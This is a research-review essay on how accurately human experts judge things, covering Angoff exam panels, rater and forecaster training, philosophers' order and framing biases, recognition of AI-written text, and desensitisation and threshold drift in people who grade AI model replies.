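Discussion did not make the judges more accurate, which may be because none of them knew how hard candidates had found the questions, so they had only opinions to share. The computer scientists who rated AI for the OECD had more to gain from discussion, since one of them might have known of a system that the others had missed.

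The comparison is weaker than it looks. Before either meeting, the same seven judges started with a correlation of 0.23 on one test and 0.60 on the other, so their accuracy varied widely for reasons unrelated to discussion or data. Each test had fewer than 30 questions, so chance could explain that gap. The meeting with real results also always came second, after the judges had had some practice.

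Seeing the results did little to correct the judges' optimism about candidates. Their average error on a question fell by only 2.6 percentage points, and the pass mark was still more than a mark above what borderline candidates scored. The judges did use the data, changing about 40% of their estimates, but the improvement was mostly in how they ranked the questions by difficulty. The chair of the meeting had told them that the data were a good guide to the questions' relative difficulty but that their estimates need not match the figures.

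### Do judges learn from the results or copy them?

A correlation that rises after judges see the answers is poor evidence that they have learned anything. Novaković checked the judges' estimates against the results of 46 borderline candidates, who were also among the 117 candidates behind the figures the judges had seen, so a judge who copied the figures without reading the questions would have scored very well.

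In *Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise*, Clauser, Mee and Baldwin (2009) gave judges on a medical licensing exam real examinee performance data for some questions and manipulated data for others. The judges changed their estimates substantially whether or not the data were accurate, although a judge who understood the questions might have noticed that some figures were implausible and resisted them.

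Judges had little reason to suspect that anyone had tampered with the data, so Mee, Clauser and Margolis (2013), in *The Impact of Process Instructions on Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data*, warned three panels that some of the data were wrong, without saying which. These judges relied on the data less. But the accuracy of the data still made no substantial difference to how much they changed their judgments, so the warning did not help them pick out the false figures.

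Margolis (2011), in *The Impact of Examinee Performance Information on Judges' Cut Scores*, is more favourable to the judges. She analysed 18 panels for medical licensing exams and found that judges agreed more after seeing examinee performance data, but their pass marks did not move systematically in one direction. She took this as a sign that they were not simply conforming to the data. Margolis and Clauser (2014) later reported that seeing the data changed the pass mark significantly for every panel, and that for most panels the change materially affected how many candidates failed.

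Pass marks can't show whether judges copied the real figures, because they are totals. In the example with three questions, a judge who copied the figures would change 0.70 to 0.90 and 0.50 to 0.30, and the total would stay at 1.80. Copying would consistently raise or lower pass marks only if the figures were generally higher or lower than the judges' estimates. Pass marks did not shift in general, which is evidence against one simple kind of copying, in which judges use the average candidate's score as the standard for a borderline candidate.

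Copying may also be the best thing to do. Suppose a judge's estimates are typically off by 20 percentage points. If half of 117 candidates answered a question correctly, that figure has a standard error of about 4.6 points. To combine two independent estimates with the smallest error, one weights each by the inverse of its squared error, so the data would get

20² / (20² + 4.6²) ≈ 0.95

or 95% of the weight. A judge who nearly abandons their own estimate is therefore using the data well, as long as the data are accurate and cover the right people. The candidates in the data are not all borderline, so expertise could still help in working out how borderline candidates differ from the rest.

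A panel whose estimates are 95% data adds very little to the data. *Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2*, on a British exam for physicians, cites research suggesting that judgements of difficulty are close to random without data and may depend on it too heavily once it is provided. "Close to random" is a harsher assessment than Bramley's typical correlation of 0.6 suggests. The physicians' exam later switched to statistical equating, which uses candidates' results to put exams of different difficulty on the same scale. Pass marks set this way had higher predictive validity than those from the earlier method, which combined Angoff estimates with another kind of panel judgement.

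A better test of learning would be to show judges real results for one exam and then have them judge another without any. If they had learned what makes questions hard, they should do better on the second exam too. *A Method for Detecting Regression of Hard and Easy Item Angoff Ratings* (Wyse and Babcock, 2019) gives some reason for doubt. Nearly all the judges improved after feedback by the usual measures, but some may still have pulled their estimates towards the middle, even for the questions they had just had feedback on.

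### Training that improves accuracy

Training has measurably improved judgments in other fields. Many employers give managers frame-of-reference training before asking them to rate their staff. The trainer explains what counts as good, average and poor performance, lets managers practise on examples such as recorded interviews, and tells them how their ratings compare with the intended ones. Roch and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, pooled the research on this method and found that it raised rating accuracy by about half a standard deviation. If accuracy is normally distributed, the average trained rater would be more accurate than about 69% of untrained ones.

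In these studies, accuracy usually means closeness to scores that a group of experts agreed on after studying the same performance carefully. The training therefore teaches raters to apply a particular standard, but it can't show that the standard is right. This matters mainly when some people don't accept the standard, as with the psychiatrists who still applied three different standards after a 90-minute training session.

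Forecasting has a firmer test of accuracy, because events eventually happen or don't. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, had thousands of volunteers forecast world events in tournaments funded by the American intelligence community. It gave some of them a short course on probability and common errors of judgement, which advised them to start from how often similar events had happened before. Chang and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing expert political judgment* that the course took less than an hour and improved accuracy by 6% to 11% in each of four years.

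They measured accuracy with the Brier score. In its simplest form, this is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.09. A 10% improvement would lower an average score of 0.20 to 0.18, which is a small gain for little effort.

The forecasting course may have worked because it taught a procedure people could apply to almost any question, such as looking up a base rate. Experts who judge exam questions have no equally simple rule for estimating how many candidates will choose a wrong option. The forecasters could also see their scores as questions were resolved, and Chang and colleagues found that practice improved accuracy too, largely independently of the training.

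We can't easily tell how much training improves the grading of AI systems, because we would need grades of comparable replies from before and after training, or from trained and untrained graders. Comparing the Spring Health clinicians with the three psychiatrists can't isolate the effect of training, because the two studies differed in too many other ways. Frame-of-reference training suggests an experiment. Researchers could randomly choose which graders to train, have everyone grade the same replies, and compare the grades with a standard agreed in advance and with one another.

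### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

Exam judges can improve when they see results. Moral philosophers seldom see any, but they are very familiar with their cases. Many philosophers treat intuitions about imaginary cases as evidence for or against moral theories. Critics point out that irrelevant details sway ordinary people's intuitions. A common reply, called the expertise defence, is that philosophers' training protects them from this influence.

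Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this reply by presenting pairs of moral cases in different orders. Professional philosophers' judgements shifted with the order about as much as those of two comparison groups. The order also affected the philosophers' later support for general moral principles.

A larger study gave philosophers a better chance to show the benefits of expertise. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, surveyed 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The cases were versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone saves them by diverting the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In Push, someone saves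 them by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. In Drop, someone saves them by using a lever to drop a person into the boxcar's path.

Each participant saw Switch and one of the other two cases, in random order, and rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), where 4 was neutral. Participants who saw Switch first rated it 3.2 on average, or slightly good, while those who saw it second rated it 4.2, or slightly bad. The average rating for Push barely changed, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. People seem to have judged a killing more harshly when they had just condemned another one.

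The order effect was about the same size for philosophers as for the others, and the study was large enough that it would very probably have detected even a small difference. Of the philosophers, 77% were familiar with both the problem and the doctrine of double effect, a principle often used to explain it. The doctrine holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. About 40% said they already had a stable opinion, and 20% claimed expertise. None of these groups showed a smaller order effect.

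Specialists in ethics showed no sign of being protected from the influence of the order of the cases, and if anything were more affected than other philosophers. When Switch came first, 26% of specialists gave both cases the same rating, compared with 56% when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The comparison included only 99 specialists, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried many such comparisons, so the larger shift among specialists may be due to chance.

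They also tested the effect of wording. In one case, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Half the participants read about how many would be saved and the other half about how many would die. The outcomes were the same, yet the share who chose the gamble changed greatly:

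| | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% |
| Other academics | 43% | 83% |

The philosophers were randomly assigned one of two wordings, so at least 47% of them must have given an answer that depended on the wording. If one option is right, the philosophers as a group did little better than tossing a coin. If the gamble is right, 68% of those who read one version and 21% of those who read the other were wrong, an average of about 45%. If the certain option is right, the average is about 55%.

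Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question, with instructions to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took roughly twice as long as the rest, but the order and wording affected them just as much.

### What philosophers can say in reply

In the disease case, the wording might act as a harmless tie-breaker, because both programmes save 200 people on average and someone who considers them equally good still has to choose one. This explanation is weaker for the boxcar case, because participants could have given Switch the neutral rating in either order, but their average moved by a whole point. Even if wording sways judgement only in close cases, test makers often look for close cases when they want hard ones.

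Another reply is that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "600 will die" to mean that at least 600 will. The certain option would then sound better in the "saved" version, and it would be rational to answer the two versions differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman respond that the wording should then have affected the second case people saw as much as the first. Instead, seeing the first case shifted answers to the second towards the pattern of answers to the first. They add that experts presumably knew the numbers were meant to be exact.

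Order effects could also be rational if the first case gives people a relevant idea that they apply to the second. A case in which someone pushes a hiker to his death might remind them that diverting the boxcar also kills a person. But this explanation fits beginners better than philosophers who have known both cases for years. If the order effect came only from new ideas, it should have been smaller in people who already knew the cases, and it wasn't.

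A stronger objection is that spending a few minutes on an online survey is very different from writing philosophy, where someone may think about a case for years, present an argument to critical colleagues and revise it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite evidence that philosophers do unusually well on problems with a tempting wrong answer, and that philosophy graduate students evaluate arguments better than comparison groups do. Training may therefore improve reasoning about cases without changing the first reaction to them. The 2015 study slightly supports this idea, because the order of the boxcar cases no longer affected philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect (59% and 62%), although it had in 2012 (62% and 46%). But which cases they had seen still influenced their view of another principle, about whether harming someone face to face is worse than harming them less personally.

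Other studies have found different biases in philosophers. In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) report that personality still predicted judgements about free will among people with verifiable expertise. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) found that philosophers, like other people, judged a moral case differently depending on whether they imagined themselves or someone else in it. The philosophers' bias was about as large as other people's but was in the opposite direction, so expertise changed their judgements without making them less biased.

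The best evidence for some protection comes from Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann's 2022 paper, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, in which they tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. Some of the biases affected the ethicists too, but in some cases the ethicists had a slight advantage. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that this is not enough to support the expertise defence as philosophers usually present it. A Daily Nous guest post with the same title suggests that the defence may only have given philosophers more time, because it is fairly easy to test experts with the same irrelevant factors that sway laypeople.

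These results are consistent if expertise protects against some biases but not others. A philosopher can learn to recognise a particular trick and correct for it, but they can also know about a bias without knowing how much it has affected their own answer. Someone who reads only the "die" version can't observe what they would have chosen after reading the other version. Test makers can get round this, without needing a right answer, by giving the same cases to different experts in different orders and wordings and comparing their answers.

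### When familiarity helps: recognising AI-written text

Familiarity made people very accurate in a study by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*. They hired people to read 300 English non-fiction articles and decide whether a person or an AI system had written each one. Those who seldom used AI for writing did little better than guessing. The majority verdict of five frequent users was wrong on only one of the 300 articles, although some of the AI-written articles had been paraphrased or otherwise altered to avoid detection. That verdict was more accurate than most of the automatic detectors the researchers tested.

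If the five readers made mistakes independently, one error in 300 is about what one would expect from readers who were each right 93% of the time, which would still be an excellent result for one person.

The frequent users had no special training, and Russell and colleagues gave them no feedback during the study, but they had already had plenty from their own use of AI. People who ask ChatGPT for a draft know that it wrote the result, so every draft is a correctly labelled example. They also read human writing every day, which provides the contrast. AI writing has recurring features, such as frequent use of certain words and a formal tone, and the readers mentioned both these and subtler signs, such as a lack of originality. The frequent users therefore met both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for good intuition, which are a regular environment and enough practice with clear feedback.

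A philosopher who reads about the boxcar for the hundredth time encounters other people's opinions but doesn't find out which answer is correct, or what their own judgment would have been if the cases had come in a different order. Software developers had a similar gap in their experience. They knew their own projects very well but never saw how long the same task would have taken without AI.

A judge who read exam questions for years without seeing the results would be in much the same position as the philosopher. Seeing the results could turn that reading into useful practice if the judge commits to an estimate first. A judge who sees the results first can copy them without finding out how wrong their own estimate would have been.

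The study of AI-written text is also limited by its very small sample of five readers. Russell and colleagues did not randomly assign people to use AI often, so the frequent users may have been attentive readers to begin with. The skill also depends on the systems' writing patterns staying fairly stable, so readers may need fresh examples as new models appear.

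## Repeated exposure and desensitisation

Reading a lot of AI-written text made frequent ChatGPT users very good at recognising it. People who check AI systems for safety often read threats, hate speech or descriptions of self-harm, sometimes for hours a day. Some are red-teamers, who try to make a model produce harmful output so that its developer can fix the weakness.

Reading such material every day could weaken a judge's emotional reaction to it, which psychologists call desensitisation. It could also shift the judge's threshold for calling a reply harmful, in either direction. And it could tire the judge, who might then pass a reply in the morning and fail the same reply in the afternoon. Any of these changes can happen without the others. For example, a nurse who no longer flinches at wounds may still be excellent at spotting an infected one. A day off may help a tired judge, but it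 would probably do little for one whose threshold has shifted over several months.

No published study appears to measure how accurately experts grade AI replies over months of work. Most of the evidence comes from students, survey respondents, content moderators and people who label text for datasets, and it may not fully apply to experts.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory separates how well a judge can tell harmful replies from harmless ones from how readily the judge calls a reply harmful. Suppose that each reply gives the judge an impression of how harmful it is. The impressions of harmless replies follow a bell curve, and those of harmful replies follow the same curve shifted towards greater harm. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the judge's sensitivity, or *d*′. The judge flags every reply whose impression exceeds a threshold, so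 a judge with a lower threshold flags more replies.

| Sensitivity (*d*′) | Threshold | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | midway between the averages | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | half a standard deviation higher | 69% | 7% |
| 2 | half a standard deviation lower | 93% | 31% |
| 1 | midway between the averages | 69% | 31% |

Raising the threshold increases the share of harmful replies the judge misses from 16% to 31%, even though the judge can still tell harmful replies from harmless ones as well as before. A judge whose sensitivity falls to 1 misses just as many but also wrongly flags far more harmless replies. A test with only harmful replies can't distinguish these two judges.

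If *H* is the share of harmful replies caught, *F* is the share of harmless replies wrongly flagged, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

and the threshold lies −½(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) standard deviations above the midpoint. For 69% and 7%, the *z* values are about 0.5 and −1.5, which gives a sensitivity of 2 and a threshold half a standard deviation above the midpoint.

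Tiredness mostly affects sensitivity. If it doubles the variance of the judge's impressions, their standard deviation grows by a factor of √2, and a *d*′ of 2 falls to about 1.4. With a midway threshold, the judge would catch 76% of harmful replies and wrongly flag 24% of harmless ones.

### When harmful replies become rare

If a developer makes each version of a model safer, someone who grades the versions in turn will see fewer and fewer harmful replies. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) tested how this kind of decline affects people's judgments. They asked 84 Harvard students to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short research proposals.

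Levari and colleagues had sorted the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical ones, using ratings from several hundred other people. In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would give participants a plant, claim that it was a natural remedy for itching, and record how they reacted when it made them itch. For half the students, the share of unethical proposals stayed at a third. For the others, it started at a third and fell in steps after the 96th proposal, to about 4%.

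The students who saw unethical proposals become rare rejected more of the ambiguous proposals at the end than at the start. The other students' standards stayed the same. In signal detection terms, the rarity of unethical proposals lowered the threshold for calling a proposal unethical.

The stricter verdicts may have been right, since a careful ethics board might well reject the itching study. But the students were inconsistent, because whether a proposal passed depended partly on when they read it. They were also not experts, and real ethics boards have written rules and discuss their decisions.

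In simpler experiments, people judged whether dots were blue or purple. The effect persisted when Levari and colleagues warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent and paid them to be. Medical Xpress (2018) quotes Daniel Gilbert, one of the researchers, as saying that awareness of the problem is not enough to prevent it and that no one yet knew what would.

A lower threshold for flagging replies can hide a real improvement in a model. Suppose a judge with a *d*′ of 2 and a midway threshold grades 1,000 replies, 200 of them harmful. The judge flags about 168 harmful replies and 127 harmless ones, or 295 in total. The next version of the model produces only 50 harmful replies in 1,000, but by then the judge's threshold has fallen by half a standard deviation. The judge now flags about 47 harmful replies and 293 harmless ones, or 340 in total, so the number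 of flags rises even though the model produces a quarter as many harmful replies.

### Why rarity can also make judges miss more

Much of the older research found the opposite effect. Radiologists and airport security staff tend to miss more tumours and weapons when these are rare. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) found that feedback explains at least part of the difference in results.

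They repeated the experiment with blue and purple dots online and analysed the results of 51 people. Each person completed one round with feedback after every answer and one without. In both rounds, the share of dots from the blue half of the range dropped from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as in the earlier study, but with feedback they called fewer dots blue. Their *d*′ hardly changed in either case, so rarity had mainly moved the threshold. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that for people who did the round with feedback first, the threshold did not fall in the round without it.

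Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often, assume they have become too strict, and compensate. People with feedback learn that most of their errors are false alarms, because there are now many more purple dots to get wrong, so they say "blue" less often. Neither group needs to do this consciously.

Raising the threshold is reasonable for a judge who only wants to maximise correct verdicts. If 5% of replies are harmful and the judge's *d*′ is 2, the threshold that produces the most correct verdicts catches only 32% of the harmful replies. A judge using it is right about 96% of the time, compared with 84% for one using a midway threshold. A developer who rewards graders for overall accuracy could therefore be encouraging them to overlook most of the harmful replies.

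Experts who grade open-ended AI replies usually get little feedback, so as harmful replies become rare, their thresholds seem more likely to fall, as in Levari and colleagues' study, than to rise. If the developer challenged flags it considered unjustified, the graders would hear about their false alarms but not their misses, and would probably raise their thresholds. Thresholds don't always fall without feedback, though. Lyu and colleagues cite a fingerprint-matching study in which rarity raised people's thresholds when they got feedback and had no effect when they didn't.

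### When hateful material is common

A red-teamer who successfully provokes a model may see harmful replies all day. In *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization*, Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski (2018) studied how frequent exposure to hate speech affects people. They surveyed 1,007 adults and 682 adolescents and ran a laboratory experiment with 76 people.

In the survey, Polish adults reported how often they encountered hate speech against Muslims or gay people. They then rated the offensiveness of six derogatory statements from 1 to 7, according to Pacific Standard's *How Hate Speech Boosts Bigotry and Intolerance*. The survey measured prejudice by asking, for example, whether participants would accept a member of these groups as a neighbour (The Journalist's Resource, 2017). People who saw hate speech more often tended to find it less offensive, and those who found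 it less offensive tended to be more prejudiced.

A survey can't show whether exposure to hate speech made people less sensitive to it, because prejudiced people may seek it out and may never have found it offensive. The experiment is better evidence of cause. After what Soral and colleagues call desensitisation training, participants were less sensitive to hate speech, and more prejudiced against its victims, than a control group. But the sample of 76 people was small, and the experiment can't show how long the change would last.

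"Sensitivity" here means how offensive people find hate speech, not how well they distinguish it from other speech. According to Pacific Standard, the survey of adults used only derogatory statements, so lower ratings could reflect either a higher threshold for calling something offensive or a weaker ability to tell offensive statements from harmless ones. If the threshold rose, a judge with the same change would flag fewer replies, whereas the students who saw unethical proposals become rare rejected more.

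The findings don't conflict, because Levari and colleagues reduced the share of bad cases in what people were judging, while Soral and colleagues studied how much hate speech people had encountered. Levari and colleagues also found that their effect reversed when blue dots became more common, so a sudden increase in harmful replies could make borderline ones look mild by comparison, even to a judge who is as upset by hate speech as before. A red-teamer who moves from ordinary conversations to a stream of hateful ones may experience both effects, and both would probably raise their threshold for calling a reply harmful.

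### Harm to the worker and loss of accuracy

Research on content moderators and red-teamers is mostly about how the work affects their health. Moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds for a decision and sometimes make thousands in a shift, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*. Red-teamers also write the prompts that produce the disturbing material. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that this role carries its own risks to mental health. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) warns that prolonged exposure can contribute to lasting psychological symptoms and substance abuse.

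These harms are reason enough to protect the workers, but they are little evidence about accuracy, because a judge's level of distress may not indicate how well they grade. One of the longer studies, *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, followed moderators for 18 months and tracked their self-reported well-being, which can't show whether their decisions became better or worse.

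Repeated exposure to harmful content can dull moderators' emotional reactions or heighten them. Desensitisation seems to develop naturally as a way of coping, according to *When Testing AI Tests Us*, but *AURA* (2024), a study of people who do content work for AI, found that exposure made them more sensitive and watchful in daily life. The same person might feel little while reading abuse at work and be unusually alert to danger on the way home.

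A weaker reaction affects accuracy only if the judge uses that reaction to decide what is harmful. A judge who flags whatever feels shocking will flag less as the shock wears off, but one who checks whether a reply contains instructions for self-harm can still be accurate without feeling anything. Detailed grading rubrics may therefore offer some protection, though nobody appears to have tested this on AI evaluators.

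Measures that protect the worker may also leave accuracy unchanged. In *AURA*, workers with longer unbroken exposure tended to find blurring the content more useful (a correlation of 0.34). But in a simulated moderation task in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, negative mood changed no less among the 110 people who chose blurred or greyscale images than among the 255 who chose ordinary ones. People who expected to be upset may have been more likely to choose the altered images, so blurring may help more than this comparison suggests. Even if blurring does reduce distress, it wouldn't correct a shifted threshold, and it could hide details that a judge needs.

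### A direct test on moderators

In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) did measure professional moderators' judgements, though over a single session. They asked 199 moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, to rate how interesting they found 16 COVID-19 headlines. After another task, the moderators judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones.

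The moderators rated 48.5% of the headlines they had seen before as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. The difference is small, but they had seen each repeated headline only once before. It was about the same for true and false headlines, so repetition made the moderators slightly more likely to believe a headline without noticeably changing their ability to tell true from false.

In a second experiment with 239 moderators, some rated the headlines' accuracy from the start instead of how interesting they were. This removed the effect for false headlines. Larger experiments with the general public in both countries gave similar results.

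An expert who reads hundreds of AI replies will probably see the same false claim many times. If the expert is scoring only tone or empathy, repetition may make the claim seem more plausible when they later judge whether it is true. Having experts judge accuracy the first time they see a claim might prevent this. The experiment did not involve disturbing material or months of work, so it provides no evidence about desensitisation.

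### Tiredness and inconsistency

Some people who label hate speech say that their state of mind affects their answers. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), one participant said that they might let a borderline tweet pass on a day when everyone seemed too sensitive. Another said that labelling hate speech, unlike other labelling tasks, was so exhausting that they had to leave the computer about every 30 minutes. These are only interviews, but they suggest that a judge's threshold can shift with their mood from day to day, which would look like random error over a longer period.

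*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports that annotators agreed more about the sentiment of a tweet when they labelled it at nearly the same time. Agreement (kappa) was 0.98 when everyone labelled a tweet within the same minute, and about 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The long gaps were mostly in later batches, when academic pressure made the annotators spread out their work, so tiredness may have contributed to the lower agreement. Annotators who labelled a tweet within the same minute may also have been working side by side, which could have raised their agreement.

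Giving people the same items twice measures inconsistency more directly, but dataset builders rarely report the results. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) did this with people who labelled techniques of social influence in text, comparing their labels from before and after a long annotation task. Krippendorff's alpha between a person's own two sets of labels averaged 0.514 for experts and 0.394 for non-experts. The experts were more consistent, but they still disagreed with themselves about half as much as one would expect by chance.

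Some of this inconsistency may not be error, because annotators may have learned from the task and corrected their earlier labels. They also worked faster the second time, which could mean more skill or less care. Agreement among the experts rose slightly, from 0.383 to 0.405, and agreement among the non-experts barely changed. If tiredness had made the labels much more erratic, agreement would probably have fallen. But agreement could stay high or rise even if all the annotators' thresholds had shifted in the same way.

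### How to detect drift

Repeated items can show whether a judge's threshold has shifted or the judge is just inconsistent. Suppose a psychiatrist grades 100 replies as safe or unsafe in January, grades them again in June, and changes 20 verdicts. If ten changed from unsafe to safe and ten from safe to unsafe, the psychiatrist is inconsistent but shows no clear drift. If 18 changed from unsafe to safe and only two the other way, the threshold for calling a reply unsafe has almost certainly risen, because random changes would be at least this lopsided only about four times in 10,000. Overall agreement is 80% in both cases, so test makers should also look at the direction of the changes.

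Judges may remember repeated items, especially shocking ones, and give the same answer again. The experiments with moderators suggest that just having seen an item before can also change how someone judges it. Leaving a long gap between the two gradings, with many other replies in between, should reduce both problems.

Repeated items can't show which verdict was right, so test makers can mix fixed reference cases into the normal work, with answers that several people have agreed on in advance. If the cases include both harmful and harmless replies, test makers can estimate sensitivity and threshold separately, but the samples have to be fairly large. If the share of harmful replies a judge catches falls from 84% to 69%, comparing 50 harmful cases from the start with 50 different ones from later would often miss the change. With 100 each time, the difference would be about 2.5 standard errors,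 which is much easier to distinguish from chance.

Reference cases can correct drift as well as detect it. Lyu and colleagues propose giving medical experts immediate feedback on a few inserted cases with known answers, or a short practice session in which such cases are common. They note that nobody knows how well feedback on only some cases works. Inserted cases also change how common harmful replies are. If 1,000 replies contain ten harmful ones, adding 100 harmful reference cases raises the share from 1% to 10%. The higher share could help judges stay alert, but the test would no longer measure how they perform under ordinary conditions.

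Agreement between regular judges is a poor warning sign of desensitisation when harmful replies are rare. Kappa, a measure of agreement, depends so heavily on how common each verdict is that it can fall simply because a model has become safer, even if no judge has changed. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) gives an example in which one person finds the only hateful post among 100 and another finds none, and that one disagreement makes kappa 0.

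A new annotator can reveal a shift in judgement that the regular annotators share. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined two who had already worked on the project. The new annotator marked 66.7% of the items as stigmatising, while the returning annotators marked 30.0% and 24.7%. Agreement between the new annotator and the other two was low, with Gwet's AC1 values of 0.08 and 0.11.

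The returning annotators may have become desensitised to stigma, or they may have learned a definition that the newcomer hadn't yet learned. The newcomer may also have had a different standard, like the psychiatrists who disagreed about disclaimers. With only one new annotator, we can't separate these explanations. A better check would be to have several trained newcomers grade replies from both the start and the end of the returning annotators' work, in mixed order. If the newcomers agreed with the early grades but found the later ones too lenient, exposure would be a likely cause, whereas a difference in standards would show up in both periods.
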